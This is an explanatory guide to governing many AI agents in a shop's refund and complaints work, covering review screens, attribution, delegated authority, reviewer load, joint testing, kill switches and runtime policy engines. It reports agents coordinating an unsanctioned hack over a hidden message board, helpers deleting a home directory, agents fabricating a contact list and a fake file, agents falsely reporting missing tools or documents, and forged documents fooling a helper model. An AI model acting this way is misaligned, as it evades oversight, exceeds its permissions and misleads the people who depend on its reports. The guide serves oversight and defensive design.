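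The agent's recommendation stays hidden until the reviewer has chosen to approve, refuse or ask the customer for more evidence. All three choices should take the same effort. If refusing requires a written explanation and approving takes one click, tired staff will approve more. The single-use approval code already guards against changes to the amount after approval.

The shop shouldn't judge the new screen by whether staff like it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested a redesigned interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

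The shop can instead compare how many planted errors staff catch with each screen. By the formula used earlier for A/B tests, distinguishing a 60% catch rate from an 80% one takes about 80 planted errors per screen. At one a day, that would take most of a year. It would be faster to have ten employees spend a day on old requests, with eight errors planted per screen for each employee. They will probably be more alert than on an ordinary afternoon, so the shop should still plant errors in live work after it chooses a screen.

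## What changes when there are many agents

Suppose the refund agent does well and the shop adds more, until forty agents handle refunds, complaints, courier claims, stock and supplier invoices, each with 1,000 runs a day. Most of the methods described so far still apply to each agent, but agents that follow their own rules and pass their own tests can still cause a loss together. For example, a customer whose $60 kettle arrived cracked might write to both the refund and complaints addresses. If the refund agent pays her $60 and the complaints agent gives her a $60 goodwill credit, the shop has spent $120 on one kettle.

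Two or more agents form a multi-agent system if they can affect what each other does or knows. Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 companies still rarely connected agents on purpose outside coding, so most of the evidence about how such systems fail comes from experiments. A company can have a multi-agent system without planning one, as the kettle example shows.

### Separate agents, helpers and other people's agents

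The shop's forty agents can be connected even if they have no way to message each other, because they read and change the same orders, stock records and documents. Agents that are meant to be separate can also end up communicating in ways nobody intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

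An agent may also start helper agents. A coding agent that has to search hundreds of files can give each helper some of the files and combine the answers. The company owns all of these agents, so it can log and stop them, but the main agent decides at run time how many helpers to start and what to tell them.

When agents have different owners, the shop controls only its own. A customer might ask an AI browser to claim her refund, and the shop's refund agent, which was designed to deal with people, would then be dealing with another agent. The shop can't read the browser agent's logs, test it or switch it off.

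### What happens to the error rates

Suppose a job passes through five agents, and each does its step correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five steps succeed in about 77% of jobs (0.95⁵).

Agents that share a model tend to have trouble with the same cases, so it isn't safe to assume their errors are independent. Shared errors can help when each job passes through a chain of agents. If five agents each fail on 5% of jobs, 95% of jobs come out right when they all fail on the same ones, but only 75% do when they all fail on different ones. Shared errors are more dangerous when agents are supposed to check each other. Suppose three agents judge a claim by majority vote, and each is wrong 5% of the time. The majority is wrong in about 0.7% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% if they all make the same mistakes. In that case, the two extra agents add cost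 without improving accuracy.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also cite Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

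Rare failures become routine when the shop runs many agents. If one run in 10,000 involves a serious violation, such as revealing a customer's address, a single agent has one about every ten days, while forty agents have four a day. To get back to one every ten days, the shop would need to cut the rate to one in 400,000 runs, and confirming that by testing alone would take about 1.2 million trials without a violation.

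Four a day is also only an average. If the agents share a harness, the shop might see no violations for 100 days and then 400 in one morning, after a change that affects every agent. That many would overwhelm a team set up to handle four a day.

### Four practices under strain

Reid and colleagues examine what many agents do to four practices that an organisation needs for even one.

| Practice | What carries over from one agent | What breaks with many |
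|---|---|---|
| Attribution: finding what caused an outcome and who answers for it | A full log of each run | The cause may be spread over several logs, or lie in no single agent |
| Authorisation: making sure each agent acts with someone's permission | Limits built into the tools | Agents hand work to each other, and authority can travel with it |
| Oversight: letting people follow the work and step in | Approval checkpoints and planted errors | Requests for review multiply faster than reviewers |
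| Evaluation: establishing that the system is fit for its job | Tasks, graders and repeated trials | Agents that pass separately can fail together |

Some of the remedies are familiar from managing people, such as keeping audit trails and not letting the same person request and approve a payment. But Reid and colleagues point out that forty copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at once, which forty employees rarely do. They add that errors may spread too fast for anyone to step in, and that the threat of being fired doesn't deter an agent that exists for only ten minutes.

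### Finding what caused a loss

When the shop's accountant notices the $120 kettle, staff need the logs of both agents to work out what happened. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why they may fail. The records may be incomplete, or they may be so long that nobody can find the decisive step. There may also be no decisive step, because several reasonable actions added up to a bad result.

The kettle belongs to the last group, so better logs would show how the loss happened but wouldn't identify an agent at fault. The shop therefore has to decide in advance who answers for results that involve more than one agent. It could make the head of customer service responsible for the total compensation on each order, whichever agents paid it.

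Linked logs help with the other two problems. Each run gets its own number and records the number of any run that started it. If the refund agent asks the courier-claims agent for a tracking scan, staff can follow the request in either direction. Every running copy of an agent also needs its own identity. If the refund and complaints agents shared a payment account, the payment record would not show which one had paid.

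Logs are harder to link when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its own agents' records with a cryptographic mark that others can check. This makes it difficult for a company to change its account later, but a signed record can still be false.

### Passing on authority

The complaints agent, which can't issue refunds, might ask the refund agent to pay $90 to an angry customer. The refund agent may treat the request as an instruction from the shop and pay. Security specialists would call the refund agent a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of an agent that lacks it. Language models are especially prone to this mistake, since their training rarely teaches them to question whoever gives them an instruction.

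The limits inside the refund tool still work with many agents, because the tool requires an identity match and a valid order whichever agent requests the payment. Limits that apply to each agent separately are less reliable. If all forty agents had the refund agent's daily ceiling of $50,000, the shop could lose $2 million in a day without any agent exceeding its limit. The ceiling should apply to the payment account they share.

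The same problem is more extreme with helpers. In the case from Lyu and colleagues, thousands of helpers lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. This is one interviewee's account, but it is plausible given the number of helpers. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of making a destructive mistake, 3,000 independent helpers would have a 26% chance of making at least one. The chance is probably much higher when the same overflow erases every helper's instructions. Another interviewee said that teams knew the dangers but ran their agents "with our eyes closed" for efficiency.

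A helper with read-only access to the files it was searching could not have deleted anything. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each helper less authority than the agent that started it, capping the number of helpers and setting a time after which they shut down. Stopping the main agent should also stop its helpers, which may otherwise keep running unsupervised.

Permission can also change during a long job. In an example by Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, notices that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this.

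### Ten reviewers

If 2% of the refund agent's runs need six minutes of human review each, someone has to review 20 runs a day, which takes two hours. Forty such agents need 80 hours of review a day, or ten full-time reviewers. Since people approve more carelessly as requests pile up, the shop might limit each person to four hours of reviewing a day, and would then need twenty reviewers. Halving the share of runs that need review would save as much time as halving the number of agents.

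The weekly sample of finished runs grows too. Reading 100 transcripts for each of forty agents, at five minutes per transcript, takes 333 hours a week, or the full-time work of about eight more people. The shop could instead read 100 runs drawn from all the agents together. If a fault affects 2% of every agent's runs, this sample has an 87% chance of including an example. If the fault affects 2% of only one agent's runs, it is present in just 0.05% of the total, and the chance falls to about 5%. A pooled sample is therefore useful for finding faults in a shared model or harness but will probably miss faults in a single agent, so the shop should sample new and high-risk agents separately.

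Average workloads also don't show how busy the worst days are. When the courier's faulty data feed sent late claims to staff, the refund agent alone created about 70 extra requests a day. If several agents had used the same feed, they would all have sent requests to the reviewers at once. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load for each reviewer and deciding beforehand what happens when requests exceed it. The shop can make requests wait, pause less important agents or bring in more people. Without such a rule, overloaded reviewers will probably spend less time on each request.

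### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Several experiments support this, though they differ in what they can prove.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on searches through a set of documents that included one forgery. In Claude Code, the main agent used Claude Opus 5 and had to pass the reading to a helper using Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Haiku alone accepted the forgery for 22 of 180 facts, and the combined system accepted it for 20, nearly the same rate. Delegation caused harm only where the main model would have resisted the forgery by itself. A company that tested only Opus 5 before letting it delegate would not have tested the model that reads the documents.

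*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, suggests finding the source of such a failure by removing the connection between the agents and running the test again. If the failure stays the same, it was already present in one agent, and if it disappears, it depends on the interaction. By this test, the weakness to forgeries came from Haiku, while the $120 kettle purchase depended on the interaction, since neither agent would have overpaid without the other.

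False information can also become harder to correct as agents pass it around. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to find the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. These were older models, and a single episode can't show how common such failures are. But the error spread even though the group included models from different companies.

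The largest of these studies, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent worked in its own container, with private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

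No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its usual browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. The others accepted this and stopped trying. Main agents often contacted others only if the task said who held the missing documents. Otherwise, some reported documents as "not provided" when another agent had them. They also submitted work before receiving replies, and did so more often in larger teams.

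Shekkizhar and colleagues used agents to label much of this material and had people check the important labels, so the labeling may have missed some failures. They present the results as evidence of which failures occur, not how often. Several of the researchers work at Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses. Still, the lack of checking among the agents they studied, across so many runs, is a good reason for the shop not to rely on its own agents to catch each other's mistakes.

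A team of agents may also do better at its task than a single agent while behaving worse. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found this in teams pursuing business goals.

### Why one score for the whole system is not enough

These failures are a strong reason to test agents together. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *Beyond Component Testing*, which maps 262 papers on testing and assurance. Conventional software testing covers the parts and a limited set of connections between them, but an agent chooses which connections to use at run time.

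Shekkizhar and colleagues found that grading such a test only by whether the system produced the right result misses many of the failures. In one scenario, a client's agent and a vendor's agent negotiated compensation for a service outage. They filed matching settlements of $24,000, and the result passed all ten checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the outage, and the researchers gave it 4 out of 10 for how well it had served the vendor.

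A shared score can also reflect the work of an agent other than the one being tested. Replacing the main agent changed scores considerably, while replacing the specialists raised scores about as often as it lowered them. The main agent wrote the final document, so it could score well without consulting the specialists.

The shop should therefore run the agents together but grade each one separately, against the instructions and interests of its principal (the person or organisation it works for), because the same behaviour can be right for one agent and wrong for another. For example, a negotiator should conceal the highest price its principal would pay, but a compliance agent fails if it conceals a breach. Separate grades are still useful when one company owns all the agents, because they show which agent needs fixing.

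For the cracked kettle, a system test would send the complaint to the refund and complaints agents at the same time.

| What the test grades | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The customer receives $60 in total and no contradictory messages |
| Refund agent | It checks for other compensation before paying, and reports the payment correctly |
| Complaints agent | It doesn't offer credit for a loss that the shop has already covered |

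The shop can't test every combination, since forty agents form 780 pairs before counting larger groups. It should start with agents that change the same records or can send each other work. Reid and colleagues recommend beginning with a few agents and a limited set of actions in a sandbox, then adding more. They also suggest introducing faults at the points where agents interact. For example, the shop could delay the record of the refund by ten minutes to see whether the complaints agent also pays it.

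### When the customer sends an agent

The shop can't put every customer's agent in its sandbox. Reid and colleagues suggest simulating a range of plausible agents and testing against those, though the results depend on how well the shop guesses which kinds of agents it will meet. One simulated agent could send complete claims within a second, another could repeat a rejected claim fifty times, and a third could misreport the delivery date.

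Customers' agents may also behave alike. If many customers use the same assistant, and it learns that claims below $100 go through without staff approval, the shop could suddenly receive many $99 claims. A limit on each order wouldn't catch this, but the daily ceiling and a count of claims just below the threshold would.

Reid and colleagues advise treating an unknown agent as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems, and giving the company's agent a narrow job. The refund agent's three tools already fit this advice. More open-ended negotiations need further protection. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' market scenarios, buyers' agents routinely revealed private spending rules to sellers. The safest remedy is to keep such rules out of the agent's context and have code check each offer against them.

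Companies that deal with each other regularly can also agree on shared rules. For example, they could require both agents to confirm the same price, quantity and delivery date before a purchase counts, and then give either company a set period to cancel. These rules slow down trade, but they are useful because a company can't reverse a completed deal without the other side's help.

### A register, identities and a shared stop

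Most of these measures depend on knowing which agents exist. The shop needs a single register of agents for the whole organisation, because the head of customer service may not know that the warehouse has started using an agent that changes orders. The limits in this table are illustrative.

| Measure | At the shop | How to check that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Each agent's owner, job, model, tools and the records it can change | Compare the register every week with the accounts that have called tools |
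| Identity | A separate credential for each running copy, linked to the owner | Pick a payment at random and find the run and the owner behind it |
| Delegation limits | At most five helpers per run, with read-only access for ten minutes | Have a test agent ask for a sixth helper |
| Linked logs | Each run records which run started it | Ask someone to reconstruct a finished job from the logs, and time it |
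| Shared stop | Switches for each agent, each tool and each model version | Use them in a rehearsal and look for helpers that are still running |
| System tests | Joint tasks for agents that change the same records | Plant a known conflict and see whether the graders report it |

The register also helps when something changes. If the provider updates a model, the shop can look up every agent that uses it and test those first. If an agent's owner leaves the company, the agent should stop until someone else accepts responsibility for it.

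Staff would probably hesitate too long before pressing a single switch that stops everything, because doing the work of 40,000 runs by hand, at five minutes per job, would take more than 3,300 hours a day. A switch for each tool lets them stop all payments while the agents go on answering questions, and a switch for each model version lets them stop only the agents that a bad update affects.

### A policy function and a risk budget

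Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a way to apply shared rules while agents are working. Before an agent acts, a central policy engine calculates

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

Here *A* is the agent and its entry in the register, *P* is the list of steps it has taken in this job, *s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record that all the agents share. The result is the probability that the action would break a particular policy. The calculation must give the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can repeat it.

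For the kettle, *A* is the refund agent, *P* includes a successful identity check, *s* is a $60 refund, and Σ records that the complaints agent gave a $60 credit an hour ago. A policy that limits compensation to the price of the item returns 1, and the engine blocks the refund. Ordinary access control, which checks only the agent and the type of action, would allow the payment because the refund agent is supposed to pay refunds.

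If several policies apply, the engine combines their results:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Two policies that return 0.1 and 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. The engine may then allow the action, block it and end the job, or pause for a correction or human approval. The formula assumes the policies are independent. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, so the engine might block an action that every policy scores as low-risk. If all twenty scores reflect the same unusual feature of the action, the combined score is far too high.

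The risk budget, *B*, applies to all the agents together. The organisation tries to maximise useful work while keeping the expected number of jobs that break a policy at or below *B*. Suppose *B* is 0.1 and forty jobs are under way, each with a final score of 0.002. The total, 0.08, is within the budget. If ten of the scores rise to 0.01, the total becomes 0.16, and the engine has to stop or correct some jobs. Kaptein and colleagues leave open which ones. They include useful work in the goal because an engine that blocked every job would stay within any budget.

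For now, the budget is more useful as an idea than as a number. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. They illustrate the framework with a product from Kyvvu, where at least two of them work. The product's scores rate how serious a concern is, but they haven't been compared with actual violations. A score of 0.2 therefore doesn't yet mean a 20% chance of a violation, and adding up the scores doesn't give an expected number of violations.

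The shop can use the shared record without the probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be simple yes-or-no rules, such as one that checks whether compensation for an order has already reached the order's full price. They recommend running a new rule for a while without enforcing it, to see how much legitimate work it would block.

In Kyvvu's product, the shared record may take a moment to update, so two agents that act at nearly the same time could both find no compensation recorded for an order. The shop should lock the order while one agent pays. If the engine fails, Kaptein and colleagues would block all actions wherever regulation requires the controls. That is safer for payments, but it means a fault in one piece of software can stop forty agents.

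Helper agents also cause problems for the engine. If a helper reads confidential data and returns a summary, the main agent's record should show that its context may now contain that data. Kaptein and colleagues propose passing on at least the highest confidentiality level involved. Their framework leaves open how far the main agent should be held responsible for a helper's violations.

### Evidence that these measures work

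The best evidence favours enforcing rules in software over relying on agents to warn each other. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments, agents' claims were checked only where the process required it, for example when a program compared two results and rejected a mismatch. In one software-release scenario, a security agent marked a package as malicious, but its message could not block the release, and the release agent shipped the package anyway. Deceptive buyers did badly in a sealed-bid auction that always chose the highest authorised bid, without anyone having to detect the deception. Changing only the channel that carried the messages made no consistent difference.

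There is much less evidence about whole programmes of controls. Reid and colleagues present their controls as options and don't measure how many incidents each one prevents. They note that companies rarely publish failures they discover internally, so outsiders mostly hear about the dramatic ones. Mirto and colleagues found that research on validating multi-agent systems relies mainly on benchmarks. Only 14 of the 262 papers they reviewed focused mainly on whether a system stays reliable over time. These counts show which topics researchers have studied but don't measure the quality of the research.

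Yang and colleagues found far more research on how harmful influence spreads between agents than on how to remove it afterwards. That influence may survive in saved memories, shared files or helpers that are still running. The shop can rehearse recovery in its sandbox by planting a false delivery date, letting several agents use it, and measuring how long staff take to find and correct every record, message and payment that depended on it.
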